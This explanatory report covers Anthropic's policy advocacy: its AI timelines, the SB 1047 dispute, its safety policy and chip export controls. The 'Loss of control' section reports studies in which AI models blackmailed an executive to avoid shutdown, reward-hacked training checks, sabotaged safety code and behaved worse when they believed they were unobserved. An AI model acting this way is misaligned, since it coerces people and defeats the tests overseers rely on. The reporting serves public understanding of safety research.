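# Anthropic's policy advocacy for transparency, third-party testing and chip export controls

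## What Anthropic expects from AI, and how soon

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with six colleagues from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation, so it may seek profit but must weigh shareholders' returns against a public purpose in its charter. In 2021 that purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, compared by the programmer Willison (2026), refer to humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, while the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

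Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

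Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a research argument for building AI despite its dangers. The worst safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so a company that wants to study the danger needs frontier models, the most capable of their time. The blogger Dubach summarises a second, competitive argument: powerful AI is coming whether or not careful developers are at the frontier, so it is better to have them there. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The whole case depends on the claim that others would build the technology anyway, and if that is wrong, Anthropic is adding to the danger it describes. One firm's restraint achieves little if the claim is right, which gives the firm a reason to ask for rules that bind everybody.

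### Powerful AI

Most of Anthropic's requests to governments rest on a picture that Amodei drew in October 2024. He dislikes the usual term, "artificial general intelligence", and in *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He meant a model, probably similar in form to the language models of the day, with six properties:

1. It is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
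2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use (text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and it does so more skilfully than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and work through it alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
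5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate, as people do.

He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The comparison to a country depends largely on the last two properties. Millions of fast machines that cooperate would be closer to a new nation than one brilliant machine would be, though that one machine would still be a remarkable scientific instrument.

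In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear from them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he raised the number to 100 million and assigned them work, including 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and intelligence. He derived neither number, so the doubling is best read as an illustration rather than a revised estimate. The more interesting change is that he presented this "country of geniuses" chiefly as a threat to assess in January, but by June also as a resource that some government would own.

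### The dates

In 2023 Anthropic thought AI might begin to have enormous effects "perhaps in the coming decade". It considered rapid progress more likely than not, but said its line of work might bias it. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer.

Anthropic gave its firmest date in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Announcing its submission on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this to Amodei's essay, where 2026 had been only the early end of a wide range. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but its introduction stated without hedging that powerful AI would exist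 before the end of the current administration, whose term ends in January 2029. Anthropic had also loosened the essay's definition of powerful AI, requiring only intellect "matching" a Nobel winner's and dropping the millions of fast copies from the list of properties.

In January 2026 Amodei said powerful AI could be one to two years away, or much further. He saw a "decent chance" of the short timeline and a very strong chance of arrival within the next few years. In June he thought it likely if progress continued at its established rate for another year or two, which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In September he still described critical levels of capability as in the future, in remarks quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

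By December 2026, AI systems have made substantial but uneven progress toward the six properties. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which leaves little dispute about that part of the definition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the coding for Anthropic's products as early as January. The length of tasks AI can complete has also grown quickly. Amodei's January essay cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, and by December agents were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI still falls short of weeks of dependable independent work across most professions, and it lags on physical tasks too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo,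 the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only by 2027.

The unhedged version of the March 2025 forecast comes due in a few months and will probably prove too early, perhaps by a year if Amodei's June estimate holds. The hedged version is not yet wrong. This is a respectable record for a prediction that many people thought absurd when Anthropic made it. It gives some reason to listen to the company on what comes next, but it does not show that the dangers will follow on the same schedule.

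### Four dangers

Amodei's essays cover many subjects, including mass unemployment, for which Anthropic has separate proposals. When the company argues for AI safety laws and chip controls, it mainly cites four dangers.

Misuse comes first in Anthropic's public evidence, and Amodei worries most about biological weapons. He argues that people with the skill to release a plague usually have careers, discipline and much to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both motive and some training, and it killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. A model that could coach an ordinary person through the steps over weeks or months would give that skill to people who want to kill at random. By mid-2025, Amodei wrote, the company's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling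 or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can run the real experiment. Amodei also raised what he considered the best objection, that disturbed people may not have the patience for a months-long project. He thought this was weak protection, because one sufficiently motivated person would be enough.

The risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks is less hypothetical. Anthropic says that in late 2025 it disrupted the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. In 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major software.

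Another danger is AI research done by AI. If models can do the work that produces better models, each generation may speed up the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. In January 2026 Amodei thought a model might be able to build its successor without human help within one to two years. The loop would leave less time to deal with the other dangers. Closing it is also a commercial aim. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

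AI could also strengthen autocracies. A dictator today needs people to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse, but a dictator with powerful AI would not need them. Amodei describes systems that read a nation's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and drone armies with no soldiers who could mutiny. A state with powerful AI might also overwhelm any state without it, which is the military argument for limiting chip sales to China. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest concern, followed by democratic governments, with AI companies, including his own, further down.

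### Loss of control

The remaining danger, and the hardest to picture, is that people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen through misalignment, when a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic has run experiments on misalignment in its own models and published the embarrassing results.

One of them, which the company reported in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. From the messages, each model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so these rates don't predict how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone. In a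 variant that is in a way more troubling, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it suspected a test.

A second study from 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, was about "reward hacking", which means earning the score in training without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the checks can fail it. Researchers gave a model documents that described such tricks and then trained it on programming exercises from Anthropic's real training process. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained. When the researchers set it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that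 cheating was acceptable cut this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model kept cheating. Amodei's explanation is that a model that breaks a rule concludes that it is bad and behaves accordingly, whereas a model that has permission to cheat has no reason to conclude this.

Critics call experiments of this kind entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may also contain traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. That is a fair reply for the cheating study, since the exercises were real, though the researchers did supply the documents about cheating. It is a weaker reply for the blackmail scenario. Both experiments support the limited claim that training can produce harmful behaviour no one asked for, but neither gives a probability of disaster. Amodei also reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it believed it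 was unobserved, it behaved worse. This matters for any law requiring tests, because a good result is weaker evidence than it looks if models can recognise a test.

### From scaling to legislation

Put together, the company's case for regulation runs roughly as follows.

1. More computing power and training keep making AI models better at almost every mental task.
2. If this continues, powerful AI will arrive within a few years, sooner if AI speeds up its own development.
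3. AI of that strength could do enormous harm through misuse, loss of control or the seizure of power.
4. Developers acting voluntarily will not prevent the harm, because safeguards cost money and a competitor can drop them.
5. Legislatures take years to act, and AI changes in months.
6. Governments must therefore act before the harm is visible.

The best-known case against this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to include technologies as transformative as electricity, which changed almost everything, but over decades and while people remained in control.

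On continued progress, critics object that AI test scores are a poor guide to usefulness in real work, where reliability matters and much of the knowledge is tacit. Anthropic points to the track record. In 2023 it listed five obstacles, including logical reasoning, that in 2019 had looked capable of stopping progress, and noted that several had already been overcome. Amodei acknowledges that the trend is "not certain" to hold. Events in 2026 have supported his view on ability, and the gap between test scores and usefulness at work has narrowed most in programming, where results are easy to check.

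Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about timing. Factories took some forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Amodei partly agrees. In 2024 he listed things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments, missing data and human institutions, and in 2026 he granted that many social effects might trail the technology by a few years. But slow adoption protects much better against mass unemployment, which requires employers to change how they work, than against a cyberattack, which requires only one attacker with access to the model. Even the sceptics see reason for concern. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Patel reports that he gives about a 20% chance that AI will outdo any human expert before 2029, that Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, and that both think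 either figure calls for a serious plan.

Critics dispute the claim that powerful AI could do enormous harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not power, that people can keep control of AI with ordinary engineering such as limited permissions and monitoring, and that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example at the firms that synthesise genes to order. Amodei supports requiring these firms to screen orders, but he cites a study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he regards screening as an addition to safeguards on models, not a replacement. He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems would keep rogue ones in check, because developers train their models in similar ways and the models may therefore fail in similar ways.

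Other critics think Amodei understates the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to advanced AI development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The classic argument for their kind of pessimism is that power helps with nearly any goal, so a system trained to achieve many goals will learn to seek power and eventually take it from humans. Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. He objects that it assumes a machine with one coherent aim, while real models pick up a jumble of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. His own argument, which rests on fewer assumptions, is that capable systems that act on their own and are hard to control will sometimes go badly wrong for reasons nobody foresaw.

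That position seems better supported, but it doesn't fit well with the company's earlier standard. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though safety might prove unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In January 2026 Amodei said that humanity's odds were good and that stopping AI, or even slowing it much, was untenable because authoritarian states would carry on. His point about authoritarian states addresses whether AI can be stopped or slowed, but not how dangerous it is. Mowshowitz sees the same shift in the prospectus, which he thinks plays down the danger "quite a lot" so that Anthropic can sound like a normal company.

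There is less dispute that voluntary safeguards are fragile. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. When Amodei described the filters in January, nothing obliged competitors to pay for similar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor worry instead about rules that keep AI in the hands of a few firms, which they say would concentrate power and leave society more brittle. The laws that Anthropic had backed by January, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares small developers the paperwork, but it doesn't settle whether much stricter rules would concentrate power.

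The strongest evidence against acting before the harm is visible comes from Amodei. Rules written early tend to aim at the wrong thing. He reports that under Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort while real risks go unlisted. For that reason Anthropic first asked only for disclosure, and Amodei called for binding tests in June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had, in his view, put the danger beyond doubt. The company has therefore not strictly followed its sixth premise. It has asked governments to build ways to detect problems early and to tighten the rules as evidence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of the first request, since they too want governments to gather evidence. A pessimist would reply that a system able to take control may give no useful warning. Amodei estimated in June that even the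 governments that had begun to act were at least a year behind.

In the United States, Congress can set one rule for the whole country, and where it has not done so, states may regulate companies that do business within their borders. When a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, it is called preemption. Anthropic has supported bills in California, New York and Illinois while asking Congress for a national disclosure standard. Both Congress and state legislatures also have to decide which models a law covers, usually before anyone has tested them. They commonly use training FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. This is a rough sign of capability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less computation.

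## 2023 to 2024: early calls for testing and the dispute over California's SB 1047

In July 2023 Anthropic asked Congress for tough rules on AI models, and it did not propose equally tough ones again until June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, prepared for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, Amodei (2023) argued that the law should bar developers from releasing a new model to the public until it had passed demanding safety tests, some of them conducted during training. He conceded that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, because even careful developers found AI systems hard to control, but wrote that this slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

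The main evidence behind the request was a study of biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, checking whether AI models could supply the steps in making such a weapon that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models could supply some of them, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips that train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, those rates imply that power was growing about six- to twentyfold a year. If that continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

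Outsiders could not check much of this, because Amodei only outlined the findings in public and offered senators the details in private. The forecast also relied on a weak inference, since growth in computing power does not show which laboratory steps a model will master, or when. The forecast seems to have been somewhat early. The company's measurements suggested that models could give attackers real help by mid-2025, but in June 2026, almost three years after the hearing, Amodei was still writing that biological risks "may soon follow" those from cyberattacks.

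In his testimony, he asked the government for three things. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, meaning chipmaking machines, chips and trained models, which thieves can copy. This included holding frontier developers, Anthropic among them, to strict cybersecurity standards. The second was mandatory testing at regular points during training and before release, with priority for national security risks but also covering attempts by AI systems to escape control. The third was funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, because the science of testing AI was at an early stage. Control of the supply chain would protect America's lead, which would give the country room to be strict with its own companies.

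Amodei's proposal was weak on enforcement. He suggested that NIST oversee the tests, but NIST writes standards and does not punish companies, and he proposed no penalty for releasing a model that failed. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, another early set of proposals, also called for compulsory "red teaming" by outsiders, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour before its release.

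### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary version of such rules for itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under its "if-then" commitments, the company defines capability thresholds, tests each new generation of models against them, and must apply stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. For example, a model that could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon would need better filters on its answers and better protection against theft. Weaker models don't need the extra safeguards, and nobody has to agree in advance on when the danger will arrive.

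Anthropic came to see the policy as a prototype for regulation, and most of its later requests to governments draw on it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks of broadly this kind. But a company with such a policy sets its own thresholds, judges its own results and can rewrite the rules. Anthropic updated its policy in October 2024, and version 3.0 later moved away from hard commitments. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to abandon key promises if other developers made no similar ones. That clause is understandable for a firm with competitors, but it is also a good argument for putting the promises into law.

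Anthropic had made part of that argument itself in March 2024, when its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* called the company's own testing "insufficient" because it relied on the decisions of a single private firm. The paper argued that the public needed tests that it could trust and that applied to every frontier developer, as with food, medicine, cars and aircraft.

Anthropic expected a mix of third-party evaluators. Private firms might check developers as accountants audit companies, universities might run their own programmes, and government agencies would handle a small number of tests, especially those involving classified knowledge of weapons. Each model would first go through a fast, automated screening, designed to err towards false alarms rather than missed dangers. Human experts would then investigate anything it found more thoroughly. Anthropic thought national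 security was the obvious place to start, though it also mentioned elections and discrimination.

The post was more cautious than the testimony. Amodei had told senators that models should have to pass tests before release, but in the post Anthropic expected a legal requirement only "ultimately", after trial runs had shown which tests worked. It feared that a cheap but inaccurate test would achieve nothing, and that an accurate but expensive one would favour rich companies. It said it would ask for the "minimal viable policy" because regulations are hard to remove once passed. It also admitted that it was not impartial on whether developers should be free to publish powerful models for anyone to download, since it mainly sells access to models it does not release.

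### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, soon turned these general ideas into a California bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that the bill would also have covered companies that spent $10 million or more modifying such a model, and would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

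The bill's target was "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. In the version before the legislature in July 2024, developers of covered models had to:

- adopt a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol", with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause critical harm;
- submit their safeguards to outside audits;
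- keep the ability to switch off any model under their control;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

SB 1047 also protected whistleblowers and required cloud computing companies to check the identity of large customers. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a new Division of Frontier Models that would oversee the audits, with the Attorney General enforcing the law. The Attorney General could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred, and this power became the centre of the dispute.

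### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood. It would support the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, and "may or may not" support it if the legislature made only some of them. The letter endorsed the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers should have a safety framework, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work, but called for removing almost everything else.

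The committee amended the bill in mid-August. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) credited Anthropic's advice for many of the changes and quoted Wiener calling the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable". According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the changes also let contractors use a developer's whistleblowing process instead of setting up their own. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the result.

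| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, let the state act only on a missing or ignored safety framework, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower power to act before harm, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No division, but the state's Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers and could set binding rules for auditors |
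| After a catastrophe, make the quality of the framework count in deciding liability | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Adopted, with civil penalties instead |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, for incident reports | Not adopted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Limit whistleblower protection to employees who report false statements or breaches of the framework | Lighter duties for contractors, but protections that Anthropic still thought too broad |

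On 21 August, in a letter signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It particularly liked the duty to be honest, since nothing then prevented a developer from misleading the public about its safety tests. It worried that auditors would have to judge compliance with vague language about "reasonable care", and that the Attorney General might overreach. In the letter, Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

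### Before the harm or after it

Anthropic and the bill's supporters agreed that large developers should publish a safety framework and be truthful about following it. They disagreed about what should happen if a developer's framework was weak. The original bill would have let the state sue the developer immediately, while Anthropic proposed holding it liable for the weakness only if a catastrophe occurred and the weakness had contributed to it.

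Anthropic argued that regulators would probably enforce the wrong things. Its leaders had worked for months on the Responsible Scaling Policy, yet applying the policy to a real product for the first time uncovered many ambiguities. A new state agency that had never built a frontier model would know less, and its mistakes would have the force of law. Liability would leave the choice of safeguards to developers, who know the most about them, and give them a reason to choose well. The July letter also argued that a developer should be liable when someone else uses its model to commit a crime. Courts do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its machine to plan an attack, because the maker cannot realistically prevent it, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help.

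Senator Scott Wiener wanted safeguards in place before a catastrophe. He argued in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public".

Liability also works less well as the harm gets larger. No company could pay for a plague that killed millions. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, a worse disaster costs its owners nothing extra, so the threat of damages gives them no further reason to prevent it. Victims might also struggle to show that a flaw in a safety framework had contributed to an attack. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, a lawsuit would come much too late. Anthropic's proposal was therefore better suited to a $500 million cyberattack than to the dangers that Amodei writes about most.

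Anthropic's position also fit poorly with Amodei's 2023 testimony, in which he called the science of testing immature but still wanted models to pass tests before release. In 2024 the company cited the same immaturity as a reason not to enforce standards before harm occurred. It could fairly reply that Amodei had imagined an experienced federal agency applying definite tests, while SB 1047 relied on a vague phrase and a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. That is a good reason to object to the division, but a weaker reason to prefer lawsuits after a disaster.

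By August Anthropic had shifted slightly, acknowledging in its letter to Newsom that disclosure alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. But it also expected that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, so by its own estimates the danger could arrive well before the rules. Amodei called for binding tests 22 months later, close to the early end of the two-to-three-year range.

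### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The office's later release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had opposed the earlier version, writing to Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's technological lead. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still objected to "substantial problems" with how the bill worked.

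Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the way the bill selected models. He argued that selecting them by cost and computing power would give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.

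Anthropic had accepted the size thresholds. On the question that had worried Anthropic most, Newsom seemed closer to Wiener's position. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these points while the legislature could still change it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the technology industry's influence.

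Amodei's explanation is also about industry. He gave it in December 2026, in a long reply to a critic on X. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), carries a full translation. He writes that Anthropic quickly reached two conclusions in 2024. The first was that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral towards it, and that Anthropic was not yet large enough to count. The second was that all the large companies hated the bill, far more than they disliked most legislation. In his account, a compromise was therefore the bill's only chance.

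Amodei says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted alternative structures for it, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of the July letter. Anthropic then tried to soften the rest of the industry's opposition and, he believes, nearly succeeded. The other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic would not agree to weaken it further. He says he called Newsom to repeat the company's cautious support, and that an investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

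Many of the bill's supporters thought Anthropic had warned of catastrophe and then lobbied to reduce the state's power to prevent one. Some AI safety advocates regard the lobbying as part of a pattern of weakening strong bills. Amodei replies that they misjudged the politics and, by campaigning for an excessively strong bill, helped create the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026.

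The veto supports part of his account. A governor who rejected the amended bill would probably not have signed the stricter one, so Anthropic's changes probably did not prevent the bill from becoming law. The veto message does not confirm his theory about large companies, but a governor would be unlikely to put that in writing. His claim about the coalition is harder to accept, because he offers little evidence for it and the companies kept opposing the bill after Anthropic had softened it.

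The critics have a stronger case about what came next, because Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. By then, Anthropic viewed SB 1047 less favorably. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier bill, although the amendments it had obtained had removed much of what it considered prescriptive.

### The eighteen-month warning

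In October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* described the company's view of SB 1047 as positive overall, but said the bill was imperfect and had failed to win enough support. The post also said governments should act within eighteen months because the "window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast".

Its evidence was how quickly AI models had improved. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, the best score it cited had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, while human experts scored 81.2%. Anthropic acknowledged that the extra help a frontier model gave to someone seeking chemical or biological weapons was still relatively small, though growing rapidly.

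Anthropic argued in the post that developers should publish their safety frameworks and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them; that the law should give developers a reason to make those frameworks effective; and that any rules should be simple and narrowly aimed at catastrophic risk. It was more flexible on the second point than it had been in July, saying that regulators might specify which dangers a framework had to address, or even the standards it had to meet, and that it was uncertain which mechanism would work best. It preferred a federal law, which could preempt state laws, but feared that Congress would be too slow and wanted the states as a backstop.

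The eighteen months ended in April 2026. California and New York had passed disclosure laws by then, but neither law required a model to pass a safety test before release. The warning about cyberattacks was well timed, because Amodei called for binding tests two months later in response to Claude Mythos Preview.

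## Chip export controls, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has advocated much bolder regulation of chip sales than of AI developers. In 2024 it warned California that a new agency would probably enforce the wrong things. Less than a year later it urged the federal government to keep and tighten a licensing system that covered most of the world's chip buyers.

American export controls cover advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs, and the machines that make them. The most important machines are lithography systems, which print circuits on silicon with light. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) systems that print the finest circuits, but it can still get some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides who gets an export licence. Congress has left the limits to the executive branch, so an administration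 can change them "at the whim", in the words of ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

The first US controls, in 2022, barred sales of Nvidia's H100 to China but allowed the H800, which the government banned in October 2023. Nvidia could still sell the H20, a chip better suited to running models than to training them. The Trump administration banned that too in April 2025, but lifted the ban that summer. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the far more powerful H200. For years both parties had agreed on keeping the best chips from China. Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the administration upended that consensus.

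### Amodei's reply to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model, V3, at about $6 million, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that limits on chips had become more important, although they looked pointless if good AI needed so few chips.

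Amodei began with the scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods and chips keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability. He guessed that this cost was falling by a factor of about four each year.

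One year later in his example, a budget of $10 million buys what $40 million used to buy, which on his scale means 52% of the tasks instead of 40%. The developer with $100 million also moves up, from 60% to 72%, so the gap is still 20 points. Neither developer has a reason to buy fewer chips, because each dollar spent on them has become more useful. Amodei wrote that in practice companies put all their savings into training smarter models and then spend more on top.

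This is a good answer to the people who thought cheap training had made chips unimportant. But the same arithmetic implies a limit on chip controls that he did not spell out. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1.6 million in three years. Chip controls can therefore keep a country behind, but they cannot keep it from reaching any particular level of ability for long. This limit matters little in a military contest, which depends on the gap between countries, but it matters a great deal for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere.

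Amodei then argued that DeepSeek had not broken the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train about a year earlier. He reasoned that a year of ordinary progress should make an equally good model up to four times cheaper to train, and that V3 was weaker by a factor of two, an estimate he considered generous to DeepSeek. A cost eight times lower would therefore have been normal, and DeepSeek's saving was no larger than that. R1 added a stage of training by trial and error, a method so new that spending $1 million on it could produce huge gains. He expected smaller spenders to lose this opportunity as everyone scaled up the method.

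The $6 million also covered only one training run. According to reports that Amodei could not confirm, DeepSeek owned around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this number of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the big American developers had.

He then argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, creating a "bipolar" world in which China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, only America and its allies would have such systems, and their temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help to build better AI. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls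 could bring about the outcome that favoured America.

### The Diffusion Rule and the lobsters

Anthropic turned this argument into requests within weeks. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked the government to ban the H20 and tighten the Diffusion Rule. The government banned the H20 in April. The Biden administration had published the Diffusion Rule in January, and companies had until 15 May to comply.

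The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, adversaries such as China faced strict ones, and most other countries could buy a limited number of chips. The rule was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through third countries. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it was also meant to keep data centres under friendly control, so companies from top-tier countries that had permission to exceed the limits in middle-tier countries had to keep 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier.

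In its formal response, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company asked the Commerce Department to keep the rule in force while making three changes:

- Let middle-tier countries buy more chips if they sign agreements with the US. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to match American export controls, guard against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
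- Lower the threshold below which middle-tier buyers needed no licence. It stood at 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, and Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warned that smugglers could place repeated orders just under it. The company did not propose a new number.
- Give BIS more money and staff to enforce the rules.

Anthropic cited news reports of processors hidden in a false pregnancy bump and chips packed with live lobsters as evidence that smuggling was a real problem. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in The American Bazaar, responded that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about how large, heavy electronics reach China. In another statement, reposted by Times of Ahmedabad (2025), Nvidia said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

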